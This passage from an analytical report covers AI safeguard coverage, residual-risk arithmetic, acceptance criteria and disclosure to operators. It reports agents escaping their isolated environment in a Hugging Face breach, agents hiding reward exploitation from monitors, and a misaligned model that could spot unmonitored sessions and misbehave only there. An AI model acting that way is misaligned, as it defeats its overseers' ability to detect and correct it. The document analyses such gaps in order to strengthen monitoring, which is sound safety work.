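The most important assumption is that the tests resemble the requests the safeguard will receive. Three thousand clumsy requests from staff provide almost no information about how it would perform against a skilled attacker who spends a month on the problem. The developer must also count every miss. One miss in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the developer then fixes the fault, it needs 300 new tests to claim 1% again, because it has adjusted the safeguard to suit the old ones.

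When a test produces failures, the developer should give an interval. For Anthropic's 91% of 187 scenarios, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 94%. This range accounts only for chance in sampling similar scenarios, not for the possibility that real attacks differ from them.

OpenAI says it evaluates its monitoring with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming. The recorded incidents are the most realistic, but there are very few. OpenAI replayed the agents' behaviour from the Hugging Face incident and found that its strengthened system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach. In September, the system flagged a real escape within 15 minutes.

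These results are encouraging, but two successes in two trials are compatible with a detection rate as low as 22% (the square root of 0.05). This figure comes from the exact formula because the approximation 3/n does not work for so few trials. The sample is also biased. OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to the Hugging Face incident, and the September escape is on the list because the monitors caught it.

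### Attackers who move between scenarios

Even accurate figures for coverage and effectiveness can go out of date when attackers respond to them. In the three-scenario example, attackers could move half of their harmful attempts from the public app and the customer interface to the contractor platform, where no classifier runs.

| Scenario | Inherent risk before | Inherent risk after | Residual risk before | Residual risk after |
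|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Customer interface | 4 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Contractor platform | 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| All | 15 | 15 | 2.46 | 8.73 |

Residual risk more than triples, although no safeguard has become worse and nobody is making more attempts. Coverage by inherent risk falls from 88% to 44%, but coverage by traffic is still about 97.2%, because harmful attempts are a tiny part of all traffic. If a fraction f of the attempts in the two covered scenarios moves, residual risk is 2.46 + 12.54f, so it doubles when only about a fifth of them move.

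The move also changes how the developer can best spend its money. Switching on the classifier in the contractor platform would have reduced residual risk by 0.95 before the move, but would reduce it by 7.6 afterwards. An uncovered scenario with little harmful activity may therefore deserve attention sooner than its current residual risk suggests.

The example assumes that attackers can get into the platform and do as much harm there as elsewhere. Strict vetting would keep f low, and f would also be low if attackers didn't know about the gap. On Anthropic's human feedback platforms, vetting would probably not have kept out a determined person. A misaligned model has an even easier task, because staff already run it in many internal settings and it only has to recognise when it is in one with little monitoring.

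Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in its internal monitoring. Mowshowitz argues that a developer should therefore give every output some small random chance of review, however harmless it looks. This seems right, and it need not take many resources. Anthropic's extra sample of 0.02% of all traffic comes close to this rule, but the company does not apply it consistently. A rate this low would catch little by itself, but a model could no longer be certain of going unobserved, and staff would see what happens in places they had assumed were harmless.

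Publishing exact gaps can also increase f. A developer could publish a range, give the regulator the exact figure, and close the worst gaps before publishing anything about them. It should also calculate residual risk assuming that a large share of attackers will move, since their present behaviour gives the lowest estimate.

### Layers that fail together

Developers often defend partial coverage by pointing to other safeguards. OpenAI describes its approach as "defense in depth", in which other layers help if one fails. The idea is sound, but people often miscalculate the benefit. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful attempts, together they miss 1% only if their failures are independent. If every attempt that gets past one also gets past the other, the joint miss rate is 10%, and the second safeguard adds nothing. A developer that has only tested the two separately cannot rule out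 a joint miss rate of 10%.

One reason safeguards tend to fail on the same attempts is that some attempts are harder to stop than others. Suppose 10% of attempts come from skilled attackers, and each of two safeguards misses 91% of these but only 1% of the rest. Each safeguard then misses 10% of attempts overall (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01). Even if the safeguards fail independently within each group, both miss about 8.3% of attempts (0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01²), more than eight times the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

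Another reason is a shared fault, such as the single setting that switched off both the blocking classifiers and the record of their flags on Anthropic's feedback platforms. Engineers often represent shared faults with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a safeguard's failures that also disable its partner. If each safeguard fails with probability q, the chance that both fail is approximately

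βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 1% and β = 10%, this is about 0.11%, whereas multiplying would give 0.01%. Shared faults account for almost all of the 0.11%, so adding a third safeguard with the same weakness or reducing the faults specific to each safeguard would hardly help.

Training can cause an AI system's safety layers to fail together in a way that has no close equivalent in mechanical parts such as valves. OpenAI relies on both the alignment of its models and monitoring, but it has observed agents that kept exploiting rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. Training that penalises visible misconduct might therefore leave a model misaligned and make it harder to monitor. OpenAI tries to avoid this by leaving a model's rewards unchanged when a monitor flags its behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not show that alignment and monitoring fail independently.

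Another mistake is to report the success rate of a single stage when a safeguard has several stages that must all succeed. Anthropic's monitors pass what they flag through a filter that reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185. According to Mowshowitz, the filter also discarded most of the true alarms in two cases. Researchers then read about 50 sessions a week by hand, so some severe filtering is unavoidable. Suppose a monitor covers 25% of actions and flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads, and the filter then discards half of those flags. Only about 11% of harmful actions would reach a person (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5), so reporting the 90% alone would be very misleading.

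To measure dependence between its safeguards, a developer can run them all together on the same attacks and count the attacks that get past every one. If two safeguards each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, and 40 attacks get past both, the joint miss rate is 4%. The developer should also switch off each shared setting or service in turn and record everything that stops working. Either result would be more useful to a reader than the number of safeguards.

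### A reporting line and how to test it

A developer could state the necessary facts in one line for each scenario and threat. The illustrative entries below are for the developer with a staff coding tool and an unchecked contractor platform.

| Scenario | Threat | Coverage | Effectiveness, with 95% interval | Date | Known exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Help with a biological weapon | 100% of exchanges | Stopped 300 of 300 test attempts; at least 99% | 1 October 2026 | Languages other than English not tested |
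| Staff coding tool | Harmful action by the model itself | 60% of sessions | Caught 270 of 300 test attacks, or 90%; 86% to 93% | 1 October 2026 | Staff who handle user data; alerts wait overnight |
| Contractor platform | Help with a biological weapon | Unknown | Not tested | Not assessed | Whole platform |

The coverage column gives its unit so that readers don't mistake sessions for users or actions. The number of tests appears beside the percentage because 90% of 300 is much stronger evidence than 90% of 10. The effectiveness figure should reflect the whole chain, up to the point where something blocks the attempt or a person sees the alert. If a scenario has several safeguards, the line should give their combined result. The date matters because a new model, a new tool or a change of settings can make all the other entries wrong.

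Nobody has yet shown that coverage figures predict incidents, and one case from 2026 is discouraging. OpenAI's March figure put uncovered internal coding-agent traffic below 0.1%, yet the breach of Hugging Face in July began in evaluations that OpenAI's monitors did not cover. The March figure may have been correct and still have given no warning, because it did not describe those evaluations. If OpenAI had reported each scenario separately, it would have had to list coverage of those evaluations as zero or unknown.

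A better test would use harmful events that people discover without the safeguard's help, such as from tips, victims or random audits. The line for the staff coding tool implies that the monitor catches about 54% of harmful actions (0.6 × 0.9). If investigators later found 20 such actions by other means, the monitor should have caught about 11 of them. If it had caught only four, the published figures would almost certainly be wrong, because a result that poor would occur only about once in 500 times if they were right.

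Developers may have to wait years for 20 serious events, and the events that outsiders notice are often the conspicuous ones. A small trusted team could get an answer sooner by planting harmless imitations of misconduct in randomly chosen live sessions, including sessions the monitor is not supposed to cover, and counting how many reach a responder. If 200 planted events produced about 108 alerts, that would support the arithmetic behind the line. The test would still provide little evidence about attacks the team had not thought to imitate, so the developer should also record whether each real incident resembles anything in its tests.

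## How much residual risk is acceptable

Suppose planted tests confirm that the monitor in the staff coding tool stops 54% of harmful actions by the model. The developer still has to decide whether to run the tool when the other 46% get through. To decide, it needs an acceptance criterion, a rule stated in advance for judging whether the residual risk is tolerable. The labels "controlled" and "partly controlled" also depend on this criterion, so a developer with a lax one could call almost any scenario controlled.

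### Forms of acceptance criterion

The simplest criterion is a fixed limit on the probability of a given harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, that would allow about one such failure every 20 years. A limit like this needs a unit of exposure, and AI developers have not agreed on one. If the limit were one catastrophic failure per billion sessions, a developer whose models handled 100 billion sessions a year could meet it and still cause 100 catastrophes a year.

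British safety law mostly requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal set out what this means in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may omit a precaution only if it can show that this burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The courts have never put a number on "grossly", so employers and regulators argue about it case by case.

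A developer can also compare a new system with an existing one. Under GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation known by its French initials, a new system must pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. Engineers applying it don't have to decide how much risk is tolerable in itself, because the public already lives with the old system. But the old system may be more dangerous than anyone realises, or than anyone would have accepted if asked.

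### The Health and Safety Executive's limits

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, combines fixed limits with ALARP. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups. Between these limits, the employer has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

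These figures describe the risk to one individual, so they are poorly suited to a catastrophe that could affect a whole society. If 500 people live near a factory and each has a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 of being killed by it, the factory will kill one of them about every 20 years on average. If an AI system had a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing everyone on Earth, each person's risk would be the same, exactly at the limit for the public, but the chance of human extinction within a century would be about 1%. By the same figures, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million would count as "broadly acceptable".

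The Executive proposed a separate rule for accidents with many deaths, under which an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if the chance of it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit would be 1 in 100,000 a year for an event that kills 1,000 people. For an event that kills everyone in the world, the limit would be roughly 1 in 800 billion a year, and no test or accident record could show that a developer had met it.

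There are other reasons to be cautious about borrowing the figures. The limit is higher for workers because they are paid and have some choice about the job, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who have never used a model. A person usually lives near few dangerous factories, but ten developers could all expose the same people to risk, so each could be allowed only a share of any global limit. Regulators can check industrial risk estimates against decades of accident records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

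### One decision under different criteria

Suppose the developer of the staff coding tool is worried that the model's actions could cause an event that kills 1,000 people. It estimates the yearly chance of this event at 100 in a million without the monitor. The monitor covers 60% of sessions and catches 90% of harmful actions in them, which reduces the chance to 46 in a million. Each extra 20 percentage points of coverage would cost $1 million a year and reduce the chance by another 18 in a million. If the developer values preventing a death at $10 million, the event would cost $10 billion, and each extra step would be worth $180,000 a year.

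| Criterion | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 50 in a million | 46 is below 50 | Keep coverage at 60% |
| No worse than last year's model in the same tool, at 30 in a million | 46 is above 30; 80% coverage would give 28 | Raise coverage to 80% |
| ALARP, if "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the gain | Each step costs 5.6 times its gain | Raise coverage to 100%, leaving 10 in a million |
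| No worse than a rival's unmonitored tool, at 100 in a million | 46 is below 100 | Keep coverage at 60%, or switch the monitor off |

The developer could defend any of these decisions in a report, but only the third would reduce the risk as far as the available safeguard allows. An ordinary cost-benefit test would also leave coverage at 60%, because each further step costs more than it saves. ALARP would no longer require the extra steps if "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the gain instead of ten. A developer that claims to follow ALARP should therefore state the factor it uses.

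Suppose the developer has underestimated every probability by a factor of ten. Residual risk would then be 460 in a million, and full monitoring would reduce it only to 100 in a million, so the tool would fail the fixed limit whatever the developer spent on the monitor. Under ALARP, each step would now save more than it cost. The result of the comparison with last year's model would not change, because the old model's risk would also be ten times higher. Comparison is therefore useful when developers know relative risks better than absolute ones. It fails if the error affects only the new model, for example because it has an untested ability.

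The estimated risk of 46 is below the fixed limit of 50, but the gap may also be too small. The monitor's true effectiveness could be as low as 86% by chance alone, which would raise the risk to about 48. A model that recognised unmonitored sessions and misbehaved only in those would raise the risk to 100. The EU Code of Practice requires a safety margin for such uncertainties, including changes in the model after assessment, weak testing and people getting round the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out.

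A fixed limit for each scenario also has a loophole. A developer could split a scenario that exceeds the limit, with a risk of 92 in a million, into two scenarios of 46 in a million that both pass. To close this loophole, the developer needs a second limit on the total risk across scenarios.

### Absolute against marginal risk

The comparison with a rival's tool leads to a dispute over absolute and marginal risk, which is unusually important in AI. Absolute risk is all the risk that a developer's model poses. Marginal risk is how much the model adds to a baseline, such as the risk from models that people can already use. Anthropic reports both. If the baseline were already high, a developer that reported only marginal risk could describe a very dangerous model as adding almost no risk.

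Some developers have also allowed themselves to relax safeguards when other developers lack them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so OpenAI's clause may not last.

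The best argument for marginal risk is that a classifier prevents little harm if an equally capable model is freely available without one. A person whom OpenAI refuses can get the same help from that model, while the classifier still inconveniences legitimate biologists. A cautious developer may also lose customers, money and influence to a less cautious one, which could leave the world worse off than if both had been equally lax.

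The best argument for using absolute risk is that every developer can say its own model adds little risk. Suppose five companies offer models that would help an attacker equally well, and the attacker needs only one of them. Removing any one model would change nothing, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together the five make the attack possible. The baseline can also rise over time. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, the total could reach about 2.6 times its original level after ten releases (1.1¹⁰). Ziosi and colleagues report a concern that this could create a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which nobody notices the total increasing.

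The type of threat should settle part of this dispute. The argument for marginal risk depends on one model being able to replace another, which is plausible when someone wants help with a weapon. It does not work for a model that misbehaves on its own inside the company that built it. Sabotage by a rival's model at the rival's company does not reduce the harm from a developer's own model, so the two risks add up. Another company's lack of monitoring is therefore not a good reason for a developer to weaken the monitoring of its own staff coding tool.

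Even for misuse, OpenAI would struggle to meet its first condition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) says that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Without this knowledge, a developer can hardly confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards unless the rival publishes its weights or an outsider tests its product. OpenAI's own behaviour also counts against the claim that caution does too much competitive harm. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, even though it says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

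As a remedy, OpenAI proposes shared standards that would require every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Shared standards would weaken the competitive argument for marginal risk, because cautious developers would no longer fall behind. However, perplexity measures capability, so developers and governments would still have to agree on how much residual risk "sufficient" safeguards may leave.

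### What twelve developers commit to

Few developers state an acceptance criterion clearly enough for anyone to apply it. The fullest evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

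A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention a practice, and 100% meant it met the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The analysis and evaluation group covers risk tolerance, the study's term for the maximum risk a company will accept.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
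| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

The highest scores for setting a risk tolerance were 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI and 13% for xAI. None of the twelve frameworks expressed tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI came fairly close by defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it did not make clear whether it would accept a 1% chance of such harm or only a 0.0001% chance. xAI gave a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considered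 its capability levels for that risk exploratory.

No framework contained a measurable requirement for safeguards either, such as a maximum rate at which attackers may defeat a classifier. None documented how the company had chosen its risk tolerance, and almost no company sought outside advice on the choice. An operator therefore cannot use these frameworks to check whether 60% coverage is acceptable.

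The scores measure only what companies write down, so a developer that follows good practices but documents few of them would score badly, and one that breaks its promises could still score well. The study also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. These limits do little to weaken the finding on risk tolerance, because readers can check for themselves whether a framework states a probability.

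A developer that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion could score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. The researchers suggest that companies have not adopted good governance methods that already exist, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. Low scores therefore may not always reflect an unwillingness to improve.

Ziosi and colleagues explain why even the criteria developers state are hard to compare. Most developers use capability thresholds, which describe what a model could do but not how likely it is to cause harm. Some stop development or withhold a release when a model crosses a threshold, while others add safeguards and can then release it. Two companies could therefore both announce that a model had crossed a critical threshold, and one might withhold the model while the other released it.

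Developers that discuss marginal risk also choose different baselines, such as human performance, the world before the model, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If a new model is safer than a rival's but more dangerous than its predecessor, the developer can report lower or higher risk depending on the baseline. Aviation avoids this problem because the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every manufacturer.

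Most frameworks also don't explain how to combine separate risk judgements into an overall one. For example, they don't say whether a model is acceptable overall if its misuse risk is acceptable but its sabotage risk is not. For a reporting scheme, the safer rule is that any one unacceptable risk blocks the use that creates it, since good protection against weapons does not make up for the harm people would suffer from sabotage.

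### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Some critics think the frameworks fail at a more basic level. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines five frameworks dated December 2023 to March 2025, most of which have since changed. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but the three writers speak only for themselves.

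Developers list the dangers they can foresee, test for them and apply safeguards when a test gives a warning. Critics object that this is safe only if the list is complete, the tests detect the dangers and the safeguards work. A test shows the least that a model can do, since someone may later get more out of it. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the three steps, and the steps are independent, it should be only about 73% confident that all three will succeed (0.9³). A framework that makes no allowance for failure at any step implies much more confidence than that.

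Collman and colleagues give Anthropic's treatment of persuasion as an example. The company acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. In their view, a developer could reasonably set a risk aside after showing that its probability was below a stated figure. A lack of understanding makes the risk more uncertain, which is a reason to be more careful.

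They want developers to publish an estimate of total risk, including risks nobody has identified. Developers would also publish the reliability of their safeguards and tests, the residual risk they will accept and the reasoning behind each number. Allowing for unidentified risks can change whether a tool meets the risk limit. If past experience suggested that a fifth of serious failures came from causes nobody had listed, the developer of the coding tool would have to raise its estimate from 46 to about 58 in a million (46/0.8), which is above the fixed limit of 50.

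Developers can object that such numbers would give false precision, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that loss of control has no relevant historical data. This is a serious difficulty, but a developer that releases a model has accepted its risk, whether or not it estimated that risk. The SaferAI researchers note that a company without a stated tolerance sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, which makes the tolerance hard for outsiders to challenge.

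The same reply applies to anyone who would forbid a model until its risk is known precisely. Forbidding the model also relies on a guess about the risk, and it gives up the model's benefits, which may include medical or safety benefits. Even a wide range of risk estimates can guide a decision. For example, if a developer thinks the risk is between 5 and 500 in a million and the limit is 50, it does not know whether the model is acceptable and should restrict the model until it does.

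Collman and colleagues are less convincing about motives. They argue that companies avoid numbers deliberately, because an honest estimate would expose their recklessness. Companies do have that incentive, but a young field without good methods would also be likely to lack numbers. The objection to the frameworks holds either way. It also does not depend on Collman and colleagues' view that extinction-level disaster is very likely, since a reader who thinks the chance is small should still want to know the developer's estimate.

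### Who bears the risk and who signs for it

Those who accept a risk would seldom suffer most from it. If the staff coding tool caused a catastrophe, the developer's employees would be a tiny fraction of the victims, but the developer gets the faster programming and pays for any extra monitoring. An operator benefits from the model and may be liable for some of the harm, but its customers and strangers bear much of the rest.

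At OpenAI, the leadership decides whether to accept the residual risk, but a board committee can reverse the decision. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a Responsible Scaling Officer approve training and deployment decisions. These arrangements at least identify who is responsible. According to the SaferAI study, eight of the twelve frameworks described no dedicated risk officer or equivalent, only three provided for oversight by a board-level risk committee, and seven did not mention internal audit.

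A named signatory has more reason to read the evidence than an anonymous committee, and naming one tells a regulator whom to question. For a partly controlled scenario, the signatory should record the criterion, the estimate, the gap in coverage and the date permission expires. Someone whose bonus depends on the release should not be the only signatory.

Even a careful employee cannot consent to risk on behalf of the public. This is the best reason for a public authority to set the limit, as the UK committee proposes, and for the developer to show that it has met that limit. The limit would have to be loose enough that developers could show compliance, because they would otherwise produce paperwork instead of evidence. The authority could begin with better-documented harms, such as serious cyberattacks. Where estimates are too uncertain for a limit, it could require risk to be as low as reasonably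 practicable (ALARP) and restrict use.

### Testing the case for marginal risk

Evidence could settle part of the dispute about marginal risk, because supporters of the marginal-risk argument claim that people refused by one developer will get help elsewhere. Suppose investigators could follow 100 people whose serious attempts a classifier had blocked. If 90 got equivalent help from another model, the classifier stopped only ten from getting it, and OpenAI's clause would look reasonable for that threat. If 20 did and the rest gave up, removing the classifier because a rival had none would let 80 more people get help.

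Nobody can follow every attacker, but developers could learn something about where attackers go when a safeguard changes. When one company tightens a classifier, others could check whether similar attempts on their own models increase in the following weeks, and report the counts to a trusted public body. The counts would miss people who switched to downloaded models, because no central record of that use exists. Investigators could partly fill that gap by testing whether the downloadable models give help of the same quality.

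Developers could also test whether their risk estimates are reliable enough to compare with a fixed limit by forecasting events common enough to count, such as serious safeguard failures in a given scenario within a year. If a developer gave each of 50 unrelated scenarios a 10% chance of such a failure, it should see about five. Fifteen would show that its estimates were much too low. Accurate forecasts of ordinary failures would not prove that a developer could estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but a developer that forecast them badly should not rely on its own estimates for catastrophes, which are harder to forecast.

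No experiment can determine how much catastrophic risk people should accept in return for better medicine or cheaper software. Two regulators could agree that a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people and still disagree about whether to allow it. Developers can make such disagreements easier to resolve by reporting the absolute risk, the marginal risk and the baseline separately, so that the people who set the limit know what they are being asked to accept.

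## What operators need to be told

An operator also accepts residual risk when it deploys a model, usually with much less information than a regulator could demand. It can often reduce that risk itself. A business that knows the model's developer does not monitor one request format can switch to another, or keep and review its own logs, which it would otherwise have no reason to do.

### Whether telling operators also helps attackers

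A public list of gaps would also help people who want to exploit them. Anthropic gave this reason in a 2025 document for withholding details of the threat models it had prioritised. But in the same document it disclosed that its new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, so it evidently thought some limits were safe to publish.

Whether disclosure reduces risk depends on how operators and attackers respond. Suppose a share a of operators react to the news of a gap by adding a safeguard that stops a share e of harmful attempts, while the news multiplies the number of attempts by m. Disclosure then reduces the risk only if

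m(1 − ae) < 1

If half the operators add a safeguard that stops 80% of attempts, disclosure does more good than harm as long as attempts rise by less than about 67%. If only a tenth of operators add it, a rise of about 9% cancels the benefit. These figures apply only if attackers cannot tell which operators have added the safeguard. If attackers could tell and moved all their attempts to the other operators, disclosure would not reduce the total risk.

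Developers could share information about safety coverage with operators in confidence, but this works only for small groups. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with 100. A developer with thousands of customers should assume that attackers will read whatever it sends those customers.

Operators and attackers mostly need different facts. If a monitor reads 40% of an operator's sessions, the operator needs to know that figure so that it can check some of the others. It doesn't need to know which sessions the monitor reads, or what kinds of misconduct the monitor fails to recognise. The developer can keep those details for a confidential report to the regulator.

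Whether and when to tell operators about a gap also depends on who can reach it. Strangers can exploit a gap in the developer's public app, but only the developer can close it, so operators do not need to hear about it. A gap in a hospital's internal tool is mainly useful to someone who already has a staff account, or to a model that misbehaves, so telling the hospital adds fairly little security risk. The risk is higher when an operator puts the model in a product anyone can use, so closing the gap before disclosing it matters most there.

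### How chemical suppliers pass on conditions of use

A chemical manufacturer may understand a solvent's hazards very well without knowing whether a customer sprays it in a closed room or an open yard. To deal with this, REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, generally requires a company that registers a hazardous substance in quantities of at least ten tonnes a year to write an exposure scenario for each identified use. The scenario sets the conditions for safe use, such as the daily amount, the length of exposure, the ventilation and the protective equipment.

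The supplier also has to show that these conditions keep exposure below a safe level. ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2016), from the European Chemicals Agency, expresses this for human health as a risk characterisation ratio:

RCR = exposure / DNEL

The DNEL, or derived no-effect level, is the exposure below which the supplier expects no harm. The ratio of exposure to DNEL has to be below 1 for every group of people, route and duration. Suppose the DNEL is 10 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and a task would expose workers to 40 without ventilation. An extractor that removes 90% leaves 4, so the ratio is 0.4, but one that removes 70% leaves 12, so the ratio is 1.2. The supplier's conclusion therefore holds only for customers whose extractors work as well as the scenario assumes. Suppliers also add up the ratios for combined exposure, so 0.6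 through the lungs and 0.5 through the skin would fail with a total of 1.1.

The supplier attaches the exposure scenarios to its safety data sheet, and each business customer compares them with its own use. ECHA's *How downstream users can handle exposure scenarios* (2016) describes several mismatches. In one, a company applies a fire-resistant coating both on building sites and in its workshop, but its supplier's scenario covers only outdoor use. That scenario requires no ventilation, so the company can't assume that applying the coating in the workshop is safe. In another, a scenario calls for wet scrubbers that remove 95% of a pollutant, and the customer has bag filters that remove 99%. The customer may treat its use as covered, but only because it incinerates the used filters rather than moving the pollution elsewhere.

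A customer whose use falls outside the supplier's conditions can adopt those conditions, ask the supplier to cover the use, do its own assessment, change supplier, or stop using the substance. If the supplier refuses to cover the use on health or environmental grounds, it must give its reasons in writing. Under ECHA's *Guidance for downstream users* (2014), customers should also tell their suppliers without delay if a recommended measure seems inappropriate.

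AI developers could copy this division of work, but not the ratio, because nobody knows what level of help with a biological weapon is harmless. REACH has the same difficulty with some carcinogens, for which suppliers use a level of very low concern or a qualitative judgement. Its safety assessments also leave faults and accidents to other laws, but AI operators most need to hear about failures and attacks. REACH is also too slow for AI, since customers have 12 months to apply the conditions after they receive a data sheet, and a developer may have replaced the model by then.

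### Medical devices and service audits

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to tell users about any significant residual risks in the documents that come with a device, even when the overall residual risk is acceptable. The manufacturer judges the overall risk against criteria drawn from its own policy. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer can add controls, modify the device or restrict its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of these is enough, it has to abandon the device, as BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains.

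Guidance from ISO (2020) distinguishes disclosure of residual risk from information for safety, which consists of instructions and warnings. For a drug pump, "check the tube every four hours" would be information for safety. The chance that the alarm misses very small air bubbles, even when nurses check the tube, would be a residual risk. AI companies often provide only instructions. They may tell an operator to review a model's output, for example, but not how many errors a careful reviewer is likely to miss.

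A supplier that handles other companies' data can hire an independent accountant to produce a SOC 2 report on its controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report lists any controls that the supplier assumes its customers have in place, known as complementary user entity controls. For example, a payroll service might close accounts promptly on request, but the customer has to tell it when someone leaves. If the customer forgets, the former employee can still log in even though the supplier's own control works.

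A SOC 2 auditor does not test the customers' controls, so a clean report covers only some of the controls involved. The report may also exclude a subcontractor's controls and list what the supplier assumes about them. AI deployments can have similar gaps. If a hospital buys an agent from a software firm that uses a developer's model through a cloud platform, each company could reasonably assume that another one keeps the logs. SOC 2 reports are also a precedent for limited disclosure, since suppliers usually share them only with customers and others who have agreed to keep them confidential.

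### What AI developers give operators now

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. It must include the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the technical means of integration, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data. The Act does not expressly require it to include which safeguards run on each interface or how much activity those safeguards cover. A hospital that buys a finished agent may not receive the documentation, because the developer owes it to the company that built the agent.

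System cards give more detail about safety, although Ziosi and colleagues note that companies have adopted them unevenly. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at least makes clear which configuration has the cybersecurity classifiers. But a card describes a model at release, so operators cannot learn from it how a privacy agreement or request format affects their own coverage.

Usage policies list what customers may not do with a model and may require human review in sensitive fields such as health. They resemble the safety information in a medical device's manual. Operators can learn their duties from these policies, but not how often the developer detects breaches or what risk remains when everyone follows the rules.

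Cloud customers get even less information. In 2025, Anthropic described its classifiers and access controls as consistent across outside platforms. It said later monitoring and rapid repair of weaknesses also applied everywhere, but with "some technical implementation differences". The company did not specify these differences, so a customer could not tell whether its traffic got less scrutiny than that of Anthropic's direct customers. Anthropic later used identical prompts to test whether different clouds block the same content, but those tests did not compare how well each cloud is monitored.

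OpenAI's account of where it monitors for misaligned behaviour is the most useful recent example because it distinguishes between customer interfaces. However, an operator whose data OpenAI does not retain cannot tell how much the lack of retained data weakens the monitoring. OpenAI also published the account in a post about misalignment, which a hospital's programmers would have little reason to read when choosing an interface.

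### A coverage notice for a hospital

The example notice below is for Eastmoor, an invented hospital whose staff use an AI agent for paperwork. It combines the conditions of use from REACH, the residual risks from ISO 14971 and the customer's controls from SOC 2.

| Coverage notice | Eastmoor Hospital, issued 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Covered uses | Summarising referral letters, drafting discharge summaries and proposing appointment times for adult patients, in English |
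| | Up to 600 named staff; the agent may read records but may not change them, order drugs or send messages |
| | Excluded: diagnosis, emergency care, children's care and any use by patients |
| Safeguards that run | Blocking classifier for biological weapons: 100% of exchanges; stopped 300 of 300 test attempts, or at least 99% with 95% confidence |
| | Monitor for harmful action by the agent: 40% of sessions; caught 170 of 200 test cases, or 85% (95% interval: 79% to 89%) |
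| | Review across conversations: does not run, because the hospital has asked the developer not to retain its data |
| Safeguards the hospital must add | A clinician checks every draft against the patient's record before signing it |
| | The IT department enforces read-only access and closes leavers' accounts within a day |
| | Staff keep logs for 90 days and review 50 random sessions a week |
| | A named person can switch off the agent at any hour |
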